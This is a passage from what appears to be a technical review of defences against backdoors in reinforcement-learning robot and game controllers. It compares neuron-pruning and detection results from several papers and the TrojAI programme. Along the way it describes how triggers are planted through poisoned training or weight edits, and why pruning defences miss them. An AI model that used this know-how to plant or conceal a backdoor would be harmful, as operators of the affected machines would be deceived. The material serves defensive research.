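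Activations recorded without the trigger appear to be even less informative. *UNIDOOR* used t-SNE, which reduces many-dimensional data to a two-dimensional plot, to compare the activations of clean policies with those of backdoored policies when the trigger was absent. The two sets of activations were indistinguishable. This would happen whether the backdoor used neurons that stay silent until the trigger appears or shared neurons with the task. A two-dimensional plot of a whole layer could also easily fail to show a change in one neuron.

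### Two triggers, the same neurons

The method in the BIRD paper, by Chen and colleagues, first reconstructs the trigger by searching for a small change to the observations that makes the agent's own value network predict a high reward. The reconstruction is rarely exact, so they tested whether it still activates the same neurons as the attacker's real trigger. They fed both to a backdoored agent, ranked the neurons by activation under each, and found that the tops of the two lists overlapped heavily.

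Chance can't explain a heavy overlap, since two random lists of 30 neurons from a layer of 512 would share about two. Chen and colleagues propose that a backdoor is a shortcut through the network, and that only the neurons on the shortcut become active when the trigger appears. The comparison doesn't test this exclusivity, because it ranks neurons by raw activation under each trigger, not by the change from a clean observation. A neuron that is strongly active on every frame of the game would rank near the top of both lists even if it had nothing to do with the backdoor.

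The finding does support the narrower conclusion that a defender can use an inexact copy of the trigger to find many of the neurons that the real one activates. It is harder to say whether those neurons are necessary, because the BIRD repair resets them and then retrains the whole network, and its results combine the effects of both steps.

### A backdoor on one neuron per layer

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) answers part of the question by showing that a working backdoor can occupy a single neuron in each layer of a game-playing agent. The attacker alters a PPO agent after it has been trained and has no access to the training. The table gives the results for six Atari games. Clean performance is relative to an unaltered agent, and the last column is the average fall in return when the trigger appears.

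| Game | Clean performance | Attack success | Fall in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 99.25% | 100% |
| Breakout | 100% | 99.86% | 98.67% |
| Qbert | 85.21% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 100% | 100% | 73.41% |
| Seaquest | 87.25% | 100% | 97.64% |
| Beam Rider | 94.36% | 100% | 75.63% |

These neurons come close to meeting the strict definition of a trigger-specific neuron. The paper proves that on clean inputs the altered agent earns the same expected return as the original agent with those neurons removed, so they contribute nothing to the task. Deleting them should not reduce clean return any further, and it should stop the backdoor because the attacker's signal has no other path to the output. This prediction follows from the design, but the paper doesn't report deleting the neurons.

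So exclusive and necessary neurons can exist in a policy network, and in half of these games an agent can lose one neuron per layer with little or no drop in performance. The result doesn't show that poisoned training produces such neurons, because here an attacker deliberately put the backdoor in one place. In the attack of Gong and colleagues, gradient descent determines where the response to the trigger goes, and there is no particular reason for the response to end up in one neuron when adjusting a hundred would lower the loss just as well.

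Atari agents read images and usually have far more neurons than a robot controller, so finding a spare neuron in each layer is easier. The paper's theory also covers a small actor with Gaussian actions, but all its experiments are on Atari. A concentrated backdoor may still be hard to locate, since the BIRD repair largely failed against the paper's backdoor in the three games where the researchers tried it.

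### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest collection of backdoored control policies comes from TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, for which the standards institute NIST ran public tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for three reinforcement learning rounds. In each round, research teams submitted programs to detect whether a network contained a backdoor. The programs were scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

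| Round | Task | Trigger | Networks | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Cross a grid with randomly placed lava | Five lava squares in a cross | 296 | 0.989 |
| September 2024 | Remember an object and find its match in a maze | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 0.947 |
| October 2024 | Drive a wheeled robot to a target, avoiding an obstacle | Moving objects that flank or tail the robot | 80 | 0.950 |

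The averages include only the submissions that passed a quality threshold, so they describe good detectors and not typical ones.

In the October 2024 round, the one relevant to robot control, the robot has two independently driven wheels and its actions are continuous. A simulated lidar gives the direction and distance of the target, the obstacle and some cubes that normally move at random. When the cubes take up fixed positions around the robot, the backdoored policy steers it toward the obstacle instead of the target. This trigger is in-distribution, and the policies learned it from a reversed reward during training, not from an edit to finished weights.

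Detectors that score 0.95 show that poisoned training leaves some trace in these continuous controllers. But they judge whole networks, so they can't locate the trace, and a backdoor spread over every neuron could be as detectable as one confined to a few. Detector accuracy by network size gives a faint hint that small networks use the same neurons for the task and the backdoor. Detectors were right about 85% of the time on narrow networks and 94% on the rest, and did worse on deeper networks (84%) than on shallow ones (95%). If a narrow network has to fit the task and the backdoor into the same neurons, its backdoor might stand out less. Other explanations are possible, and the evidence is thinner than the percentages suggest, since the 640 judgements behind them come from eight detectors judging the same 80 networks.

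The programme also studied repair, and Reese and colleagues list completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

### Deleting neurons from a continuous controller

No published study appears to have run the necessity test on a small fully connected actor trained offline from recorded data, the kind of policy that BAFFLE poisons. In January 2025, *UNIDOOR* described pruning as an unexplored defense against backdoors in reinforcement learning.

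The closest experiment is in *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which attacked Decision Transformers. These models learn from recorded trajectories to predict the next action from recent states, recent actions and the reward still to be collected. The models had three layers and represented each input as 128 numbers. They were tested on the robot-control tasks Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D. The attacker fine-tuned a trained model on ten trajectories so that the trigger would produce the largest allowed value on every joint. An attack counted as successful if every component of the action came within a fixed distance of its target.

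Dai and colleagues then deleted neurons in two ways. The first method deleted the neurons whose activation changed most between clean and triggered inputs. The second, a standard way to shrink a network, did not use the trigger and deleted the neurons with the smallest weights. Attack success was 100% before every deletion. The table gives averages over the three robots, with clean return as a fraction of an unattacked model's.

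| Neurons deleted | Attack success, trigger-responsive neurons | Clean return, before and after | Attack success, smallest-weight neurons | Clean return, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.0% | 0.85 → 0.67 | 100% | 0.84 → 0.66 |
| 2% | 66.7% | 0.88 → 0.76 | 100% | 0.87 → 0.80 |
| 5% | 57.3% | 0.63 → 0.41 | 100% | 0.78 → 0.50 |
| 10% | 57.3% | 0.72 → 0.44 | 100% | 0.82 → 0.56 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 0.72 → 0.38 | 100% | 0.80 → 0.29 |

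Comparing the two methods is a reasonable test of whether the trigger-responsive neurons are necessary for the backdoor. Deleting the smallest-weight neurons hurt task performance about as much but didn't weaken the backdoor. The trigger-responsive neurons therefore carry part of the backdoor, and the drops in attack success on the left aren't just a side effect of a broken network.

Deleting 1% of these neurons reduced the clean return by a fifth. Deleting neurons that served only the trigger would not have reduced it, so the result suggests that the neurons also serve the clean task, at least those that respond most strongly to the trigger. A few neurons that serve only the trigger could still be ranked among the shared ones.

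The numbers are noisy. Dai and colleagues used one random seed and one target action, and clean return before any deletion ranges from 0.63 to 0.88 across rows that should start at about the same value. The 66.7% attack success is an average over three robots, so it may mean that the backdoor vanished in one and survived intact in the other two. The deletion rule also requires the trigger, so a defender couldn't use it, and any rule that has to guess the neurons from clean data would probably do worse. A backdoor that an attacker adds to a finished transformer may also be stored in different parts of the network than one that a small actor learns from poisoned records.

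Dai and colleagues suggest that backdoors in continuous action spaces may differ from those in classifiers. *When the World Lies* (2026), which presents an attack on learned models of an environment, likewise notes that the common defences came from classification, where the backdoor sits in a small subset of neurons. But continuous actions may not be the whole explanation, because neurons that serve both the trigger and the normal task also turn up in a small classifier. *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) planted a backdoor in a fully connected network that labels network traffic as normal or malicious. Pruning by average activation, in all layers or only the first or last, didn't remove it. The researchers also measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the trigger's presence. They expected values of 0 or 1 if trigger neurons and ordinary neurons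 were separate. They found many values in between and concluded that most neurons served both purposes.

The correlations are weaker evidence than the failed pruning, because a neuron that fires only for the trigger would also have a correlation below 1 if it fired more strongly on some inputs than on others. Still, this network takes a list of numbers as input and has only fully connected layers, so it resembles a robot's actor more closely than the image classifiers in which pruning worked do.

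## Is a neuron that stays silent on clean states a good suspect in reinforcement learning?

A defender who can't activate the trigger has to use clean data to choose which neurons to prune, and Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning picks the least active ones. This assumes that a neuron dormant on clean inputs is either useless or part of the backdoor. In reinforcement learning, training makes many neurons dormant even without an attack, and others are quiet only because the states where they are useful are rare.

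### Neurons that training silences

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored each neuron by its average absolute activation, divided by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{m_i}{(m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_H)/H}$$

Here m_i is neuron i's average absolute output over a set of states, and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. The scores in a layer average 1 (the paper gives their sum as 1, which doesn't fit the formula), so τ = 0.1 picks out neurons with at most a tenth of the layer's average activity, and τ = 0 picks out only those silent in every sampled state.

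Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily as they trained DQN, an algorithm that learns how much reward each action will bring, on Atari games. The share also rose in SAC agents controlling four simulated robots, including Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, in both the actor and the critic (the network that estimates future reward). The SAC actors had two layers of 256 neurons, so dormant neurons also occur in small controllers like those at issue here.

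Neurons seem to go dormant mainly because the training targets keep moving. In an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell as training went on, but it rose when the researchers reshuffled the labels at intervals. DQN has moving targets because it trains towards its own changing estimates. It still accumulated dormant neurons when it learned offline from a fixed dataset, but the number fell when the researchers replaced its targets with fixed random ones.

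Dormant neurons mostly stayed dormant. Sokar and colleagues deleted them during training, every 200,000 steps for SAC, and the return didn't change. They also proposed ReDo, which at regular intervals gives each dormant neuron fresh random incoming weights, so that it can respond to inputs again, and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's output doesn't jump. Zeroing the outgoing weights would also disconnect a silent trigger neuron, as pruning does. ReDo improved DQN's scores, while recycling random neurons or the most active ones made performance collapse. On the robots, ReDo only kept performance steady, perhaps because those networks were already larger than necessary.

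### How much silence is normal

Later work found that dormancy varies widely between networks. In *Hadamard Representation*, Kooi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that about 60% of neurons were dormant in the last hidden layer of DQN with ReLU activations on Atari. They found almost none in two recent continuous-control methods, SimbaV2 and MR.Q. Both methods use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals for each input.

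How suspicious a silent neuron is depends on how many neurons training alone has silenced. Suppose a backdoor occupies five silent neurons in a layer of 256. If training has silenced 60% of the layer, about 154 neurons, only 3% of the silent neurons belong to the backdoor, compared with all of them if training has silenced none. A defender can still prune the whole silent group, because removing neurons that are silent on every clean state doesn't change the policy's behavior on those states. But finding silent neurons in a plain ReLU actor is no sign that it has a backdoor.

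For actors trained offline, the closest evidence comes from Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They used the offline algorithm IQL to train policies to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, for between 250,000 and 2 million steps. Returns stayed about the same, but the actor's fraction of active units kept falling. This is the share of neurons with a positive input sum in a given state, averaged over states. A value of 25% could mean that a quarter of a layer's neurons are always on and the rest are dead, or that every neuron is on in a quarter of the states. The dead neurons in the first layer could be pruned harmlessly, but the second layer has none. So the result shows that offline actors have fewer active neurons per state, on average, after long training, but it does not show whether they contain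 more neurons that a defender could safely delete.

Behavioural cloning should silence fewer neurons because its targets, the recorded actions, are fixed. But *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) reports that a large learning rate can produce dead ReLU neurons in behavioural cloning too. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) also tracks dormant neurons during offline training, though its argument concerns the critic. None of these papers reports how many neurons are normally dormant in a clean, offline-trained locomotion actor, which is the number a defender would most like to have.

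### Neurons for rare states

Some quiet neurons are necessary. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer of a two-legged walker outputs 2.0 while the walker is recovering from a stumble, which is 1% of states, and zero otherwise. Its mean activation is 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.02. If the average neuron in the layer has a mean of 0.5, this neuron's score is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, well below the threshold τ of 0.1 that Sokar and colleagues mostly used for DQN. A neuron that fires only for a trigger scores 0 on clean states. Fine-pruning would delete both long before it reached the neurons that move the legs in ordinary walking.

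If the neuron's outgoing weight to a knee motor is 0.4, it adds 0.8 during a recovery to a torque that ranges from −1 to 1. Pruning the neuron removes that push. Because the neuron fires in only 1% of states, the squared change in torque averaged over all states is 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064, the same as an error of 0.08 on every step. A defender who compared the actions before and after pruning on logged data could easily accept an error that small. The walker would also walk normally until it stumbled. If it stumbles once per episode at a random moment, and the missing push causes a fall that ends the episode, it loses about half its return on average.

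Recordings from a real robot show activity of this kind. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) ran a transformer controller on a full-sized humanoid. When the robot caught its foot on a step, the average activity of the 192 neurons in the last layer spiked, and the robot freed itself by lifting its legs higher and faster. Some neurons were also highly active on flat ground and quiet on a downhill slope. The researchers didn't remove any neurons, so they didn't show that the recovery depended on the ones that spiked. The robot had never encountered steps in training, which is a problem for a defender because even a complete copy of the training data would contain no examples of a foot caught on a step.

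Pruning experiments in other fields support the same conclusion. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruning an image classifier barely changed its overall accuracy but worsened its predictions on rare kinds of image. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found the same for rare diseases in medical images with every pruning method tested, though methods that used gradients did less damage.

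*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that removing individual weights from a policy cannot worsen certified bounds on its robustness, meaning guaranteed limits on the harm that small disturbances to the observations can do. This doesn't contradict the points above, because the paper counts the performance lost to pruning separately, and that would include the loss of a stumble recovery. For example, a network with every weight removed can't walk, but no disturbance can affect it because it takes the same action whatever it observes.

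### The choice of clean states

Whether the recovery neuron looks silent depends on the states the defender runs through the network. Sokar and colleagues scored SAC neurons on 256 states at a time and DQN neurons on 64. A neuron that is active on 1% of states has about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁶) of looking completely silent in a random batch of 256, and a 53% chance in a batch of 64.

Taking more states helps less than it seems to, because logged states come from consecutive steps and so aren't independent. Suppose the walker stumbles at random, once per 1,000 steps on average, and takes ten steps to recover. A sample of 2,000 independent states would miss every recovery about twice in a billion tries. Two logged episodes also contain 2,000 states, but there is a 14% chance that the walker doesn't stumble in either of them. Sokar and colleagues found that the dormant share hardly changed between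 batches of 32 and 1,024 states. That is weak reassurance, because at their threshold of τ = 0.1 the recovery neuron counts as dormant even when it fires on some states in the batch.

The defender has roughly three sources of states, and each distorts the ranking differently.

Recorded training data can cover many situations, especially if it includes a half-trained policy falling over. But it may also contain the trigger, as one record in ten did in the BAFFLE attack. At that rate, the trigger neuron in the two-neuron network, which outputs 4 on triggered records, would have a mean activation of 0.4, twenty times the recovery neuron's. A defender who pruned the neuron with the lowest mean activation would then delete the stumble recovery and keep the backdoor.

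The policy's own rollouts, such as the firm's machine logs, are cleaner if nobody has shown the machine the trigger. They also show which neurons the policy uses in practice, whereas recordings from other policies may include states it never visits. However, a better policy gets into trouble less often, so its emergency neurons fire less in these rollouts and are harder to tell apart from trigger neurons.

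This difference may also explain why Sokar and colleagues could delete dormant neurons without hurting performance. SAC learns from a buffer of its past experience, and theirs held a million steps, the whole training run, including the early falls. If they drew their scoring states from that buffer, a neuron counted as dormant only if it stayed silent through a lot of clumsy walking. The agents also kept training after each deletion, so they could recover from small drops in performance. A defender who has only a finished controller and logs of it working well has neither advantage.

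Perturbed starts deal with the problem most directly. The defender starts episodes in awkward postures, or pushes the robot as it walks, and records what happens, which usually takes a simulator. Adding random noise to logged observations is easier, but it could make the trigger neuron fire, and the neuron would then rank as useful and escape pruning. Zhao and colleagues' trigger changes one sensor reading without changing the readings that normally move with it, and independent noise on each sensor creates the same kind of mismatch.

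### Why mean activation fails for tanh

A low mean implies that a ReLU neuron is usually near zero, but not that a tanh neuron is, because tanh outputs run from −1 to 1 and large positive and negative values can cancel. Kooi and colleagues count a tanh neuron as dormant when its output is stuck near −1 or 1 whatever the observation, and about 40% of the tanh neurons in their DQN networks met this definition. Sokar's score would miss them, because a constant output of 1 counts as high activity. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling such neurons saturated instead of dormant.

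The table compares three measures on invented neurons. The last column gives the largest distance between a neuron's output on any clean state and its average output.

| Neuron | Output on clean states | Mean | Mean absolute value | Largest departure from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, trigger only | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU, stumble recovery | 2 on 1% of states, otherwise 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
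| Tanh, drives the gait | 0.9 on half of states, −0.9 on the rest | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tanh, stuck | always 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Tanh, trigger only | always −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Pruning the three tanh neurons in order of mean absolute value, lowest first, deletes the gait neuron first. Using the plain mean instead deletes the trigger neuron first, but only by luck, because a trigger neuron that rested at 0.98 and swung to −0.98 would be deleted last. Ranking by the largest departure from the mean gets all five right, provided that the clean states include a stumble.

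Setting a tanh neuron to zero is also the wrong way to delete it, because a stuck neuron adds a fixed amount to the next layer, like a bias term. Kooi and colleagues found that in the game Seaquest this hidden bias grew until it contributed about as much to DQN's output as the live neurons did. Suppose the trigger neuron in the table has an outgoing weight of 0.5, so it contributes −0.49 on clean states and about 0.49 when the trigger appears. Fixing its output at either zero or −0.98 removes the backdoor, but zero also shifts every clean action by 0.49, while −0.98 leaves clean actions unchanged.

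Neurons can also be scored by the size of the gradient they receive during training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measure gradients, not activations!* and found that activation scores picked the wrong neurons in networks with tanh, layer normalisation or parallel branches. Pruning low-gradient neurons from a network controlling a simulated dog reduced its return less than pruning low-activation ones. But Liu, Wu and colleagues also proved that in a plain ReLU network a silent neuron has zero gradient, as in the two-neuron example, so on clean data a trigger neuron looks the same as a dead one by either measure.

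### An adapted ranking

These findings suggest a different ranking for policies, though nobody seems to have tested it on a backdoored one.

1. Collect clean states from a source that the policy's supplier did not control. Include starts, slopes, pushes and recoveries, and keep whole episodes.
2. Compute each neuron's average output over these states.
3. Hold one neuron at a time at its average, run all the states through the network again, and record the largest change in any component of the action. For the recovery neuron this is 1.98 × 0.4 ≈ 0.79, although its average output is tiny.
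4. List the neurons whose largest change is close to zero.
5. For each neuron on the list, check how much the action would change if the neuron did fire. Those that could move the action are the suspects.
6. Remove the suspects by holding them at their averages.

Step 3 works for any activation function because it measures the neuron's effect on the action, not its output. Step 5 borrows from *PRIME* (2026), which studies a policy shared by a group of drones. *PRIME* calls a neuron silent only if its activation is low and the network's output is insensitive to it. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that dormant and silent neurons are the same under mild conditions. This is risky to assume in a backdoored network. In the two-neuron example, the trigger neuron is inactive on clean data, but each unit of its activation changes the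 network's output by one.

The suspects will still include neurons for emergencies that the clean states happen not to contain. A neuron for freeing a trapped foot and a neuron that responds to the attacker's sticker both stay silent in every clean recording and have a strong effect when they fire. They differ in whether the action they cause is good, which can only be judged in a state where they fire.

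The ranking can also miss a backdoor. If the trigger is an unusual mix of ordinary readings, its neuron may fire weakly on similar clean states, and step 4 would then leave it off the list. The list never includes neurons that serve both the gait and the trigger, as some in Dai and colleagues' models seemed to.

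## How much skill does a policy lose when neurons are removed and actions are continuous?

Pruning can remove a backdoor but make the policy worse at its task. Researchers can measure this loss by pruning policies that have no backdoor, because any drop in performance then comes from the pruning.

Small output errors often leave a classifier's label unchanged, but a continuous controller passes every one of them to the motors.

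### How far the action moves

In an actor with a Gaussian policy, the mean action is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer:

$$\mu(s) = b + \sum_i w_i\, h_i(s).$$

Here h_i(s) is the activation of neuron i in state s, and w_i holds its outgoing weights, one for each component of the action. Pruning neuron k removes one term from the sum, so the mean action shifts by

$$\Delta(s) = -w_k\, h_k(s).$$

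Holding the neuron at its clean average instead shifts the action component by −w_k(h_k(s) − h̄_k), which is zero whenever the neuron is at that average. Pruning a neuron one layer earlier changes the input of each neuron i in the next layer by h_k(s) times the connecting weight W_ik. ReLU and tanh never magnify a change, so the shift in one action component is at most |h_k(s)| Σ_i |w_i W_ik|.

When several neurons are removed from the last layer, the shifts in the action add up. If removing each of twenty neurons shifts a torque by 0.05, the total shift is about 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22 when the signs are random and 1.0 when they are all the same.

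A common way to compare a shift with the policy's own randomness is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, whose means are |Δ| apart, cross halfway between the means. Each has probability Φ(|Δ|/2σ) on its own side of the crossing point, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the rest on the other side. The distance is therefore

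$$D_{TV} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\Delta|}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

which for small shifts is about 0.4|Δ|/σ. If the action has several components with the same σ, |Δ| is the length of the shift vector. For a neuron with an output of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, the shift is 0.05. With σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.20, so someone who saw a single action and had to guess which policy produced it would be right about 60% of the time.

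### What feedback does to a small error

The effect of a shift on the return depends mostly on what the robot does next. Let x be the robot's distance from where it should be, and suppose that pruning adds a constant error e at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + e.$$

If a = 0.9, the robot corrects a tenth of its deviation x at each step, and x settles at 10e, where e is the error added per step. If a = 1.1, the deviation grows, and after 50 steps x is about 1,164e. With an error of 0.001 per step, x settles at 0.01 in the first case and reaches about 1.16 after 50 steps in the second.

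Pruning can also change how quickly errors grow or shrink, because the removed neurons may be the ones that correct them. For example, suppose a pole tips over unless the controller acts, and its lean x follows x_{t+1} = 1.05x_t + u_t, where u is the controller's action. The original controller uses u = −0.2x, so the lean shrinks by 15% per step. If the pruned neurons supplied four-fifths of that response, the controller becomes u = −0.04x and the lean grows by 1% per step. A lean of 0.01 then reaches about 1.45 after 500 steps. The original controller kept the pole nearly upright, so its logs may contain no lean above 0.01. On those states the two controllers' actions differ by at most 0.0016, so a defender who compared actions only on the logs would approve the pruned controller even though it lets the pole fall.

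Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a similar problem can arise for policies that learn to copy an expert from recordings, even when the system damps disturbances on its own. If the expert and the learned policy are both smooth and deterministic, then in the worst case the error during execution exceeds the error on the recorded states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Earlier theory for discrete actions gives growth that is at most polynomial. The theorem covers learners that see only recordings, whereas a pruned policy starts from a network that already works, so the result points to a possible risk for pruning but does not predict how much skill a pruned policy will lose. They also prove that simple copying works when the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's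 path, which is another reason for a defender to collect recordings that include pushes and awkward starts.

### A bound on the lost return

Vyas and colleagues try to bound the loss directly in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, the paper that hid a backdoor in one neuron per layer. Their Theorem 2 concerns J(π), the expected discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value. The policy is Gaussian with a fixed σ and one hidden layer, and its inputs lie between 0 and 1. For the original policy π and a pruned version π_p,

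$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)| \le 2 r_{max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B_j}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right], \qquad B_j = L \sum_i |W_{2,i}\, W_{1,ij}|.$$

Here r_max is the largest reward, δ is an upper bound on how much the next-state probabilities differ between the two policies, and L is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU and tanh). W₁ and W₂ are the weights into and out of the hidden layer.

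A defender would remove neurons, and the main text introduces π_p as the policy without the neurons on the backdoor's path. The proof in the appendix is instead for a policy that keeps every hidden neuron and sets to zero all the weights from one input j, such as a single joint's speed. The proof also works for deleting a hidden neuron if the largest value of |w_k h_k(s)| replaces B_j.

Three other details affect how to read the bound:

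- The proof converts a Kullback–Leibler divergence into a total variation distance with a factor of √2, where Pinsker's inequality allows 1/√2. The result is still valid, but the term with B_j is twice as large as it needs to be.
- The theorem leaves δ as an unknown constant. Both policies act in the same environment, so their next states can differ only because their actions do, and δ can't exceed the largest total variation distance d between the two policies in any state. Using d for both terms turns the whole bound into 2r_max d/(1−γ)².
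- Rewards can be negative, for instance when a robot pays for using energy. The proof then works only if r_max means the largest reward in absolute value.

The numbers are discouraging. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.1 and B_j = 0.05, the term with B_j alone gives

$$2 r_{max} \times \frac{0.05}{0.1 \times 0.01} = 100\, r_{max}.$$

If rewards run from 0 to r_max, the largest possible return is r_max/(1−γ), which is also 100r_max. The returns of two policies can't differ by more than that, so the bound is uninformative. The tighter form of Pinsker's inequality halves this term, but a δ of only 0.01 adds another 198r_max. The version with d guarantees a loss of at most a tenth of the largest return only if d is at most 0.0005. With σ = 0.1, that allows the mean action to shift by roughly 0.0001.

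The bound gets worse as the policy becomes more deterministic. Reducing σ to 0.01 raises the term with B_j to 1,000r_max, and as σ approaches zero it grows without limit. The total variation distance between two deterministic policies is 1 in any state where their actions differ, however small the difference. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly show that learning a deterministic expert's continuous actions to within a small total variation distance isn't feasible. Deterministic policies are common because many controllers act on the mean at test time. A useful guarantee would have to account for how far the action moves and how strongly the robot corrects itself, and the theorem accounts for neither. Its failure isn't evidence that pruning does much harm, so the loss of skill has to be measured in experiments.

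### Networks that become sparse or small during training

The most encouraging results come from removing weights during training. In *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) trained SAC and PPO on five simulated robots, including Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. They gradually removed the smallest weights between one-fifth and four-fifths of the way through training, which gave the network time to adjust. On average, removing 80–90% of the weights reduced performance only minimally, though PPO's results were noisier. Actors could also be shrunk more easily than critics. Cutting the actor from its standard 34% of the combined parameters to 10% rarely hurt performance.

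Spare width seems to account for some of this tolerance. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) notes that in experiments by Graesser and colleagues, PPO almost totally collapsed at 99% sparsity but performed strongly at the same sparsity in networks five times as wide. The standard PPO actor in those experiments had two layers of 64 neurons. On Half-Cheetah, that actor has about 5,600 weights and would keep about 56 at 99% sparsity, while one five times as wide would keep about 1,100.

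Results on harder tasks are mixed. In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025), policies for five simulated humanoid tasks learned reasonably well with 50% of their weights removed, but training collapsed early at 95%. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gradually pruning only the actor during training raised the success rate on a set of manipulation tasks from 73% to 81%, while pruning the critic as well gave a success rate of 75%.

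A defender can learn little from these results about deleting neurons, because a network can lose 90% of its weights and still have every neuron, each with fewer connections. *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) notes that removing whole neurons usually lowers a network's accuracy more than removing the same share of scattered weights.

Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021), in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*, tested how few neurons a policy needs if it is small from the start. They looked for the smallest networks that came within about 10% of a target return, first shrinking the actor and critic together and then the actor alone. The table gives the results for SAC, whose default actor has two layers of 256 neurons. Returns are averaged over six runs. On Pendulum and Reacher, returns are negative and the best possible return is zero.

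| Task | Return, default actor | Smallest adequate actor | Its return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | −139.9 | two layers of 4 | −153.9 |
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | −5.96 | two layers of 16 | −6.02 |
| Half-Cheetah (run) | 11,555 | two layers of 32 | 9,619 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 3,366 | two layers of 64 | 3,109 |

The smallest actors were enough for the tasks that need precision, probably because these tasks have the fewest joints to control. A balancing policy can therefore be tiny, but a defender may not be able to cut a trained policy from 256 neurons per layer to four, because training may have spread the balancing skill over all 256.

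### Pruning a finished policy

In *PoPS*, Livne and Cohen (2020) treated lost performance as the main obstacle to pruning in deep reinforcement learning, and they addressed it by alternating pruning with retraining. A defender who can't retrain a pruned controller has a harder problem. Their four tasks were Cartpole, Lunar Lander, Pong and Pacman, which normally have discrete actions.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) ran the experiment closest to what a defender would do, in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*. They used PPO to train an actor for a small simulated car. The actor has two tanh layers of 256 neurons, takes 29 numbers describing the lane, pedestrians and stop signs, and outputs a speed and a turning rate. At test time it uses the mean action. They scored each neuron by the size of its incoming and outgoing weights and its bias,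 and kept the 64 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, which left 6,210 of the actor's 73,986 parameters.

Irfan and colleagues removed three-quarters of the neurons in each layer of the actor, and the pruned actor failed all five driving tasks. It completed three of eight lane-following episodes on a small loop, three of eight on a larger loop, and none with crossing pedestrians. On the task with a stop sign, it broke the stop rule in every episode. Liu and colleagues pruned about the same share of one layer of their classifiers with little loss of accuracy. The comparison is rough because Irfan and colleagues pruned both layers at once and chose neurons by weight size, not activity. They also report no results for intermediate widths, so their experiment doesn't show how much skill the policy would lose if only 5% of the neurons were removed.

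Sixty-four neurons per layer were enough, though, because the pruned actor passed all five tasks after Irfan and colleagues retrained it to copy the original on states from all five. When the states came only from the hardest task, which combines pedestrians and a stop sign, it completed every episode of the two stop-sign tasks and no episodes of the other three. So a repair can restore skill on the tasks its data cover and leave the policy unable to do the others. The choice of clean logs is therefore as important to a machine's owner as the choice of neurons.

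In much larger policies, such as vision-language-action models, the skill lost depends heavily on what is removed. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. In *Towards Efficient Robotic Manipulation Models with Self-Recursive Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights from trained manipulation policies without retraining. The table gives success rates on one set of simulated object-handling tasks for MATE, a smaller policy that is not a vision-language-action model. Unpruned, MATE succeeded 72.0% of the time.

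| Rule for choosing weights | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smallest first | 69.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Size and input activity (Wanda) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Estimated effect on the action error (Taylor) | 72.5% | 66.5% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
| All three combined (the new method) | 68.5% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

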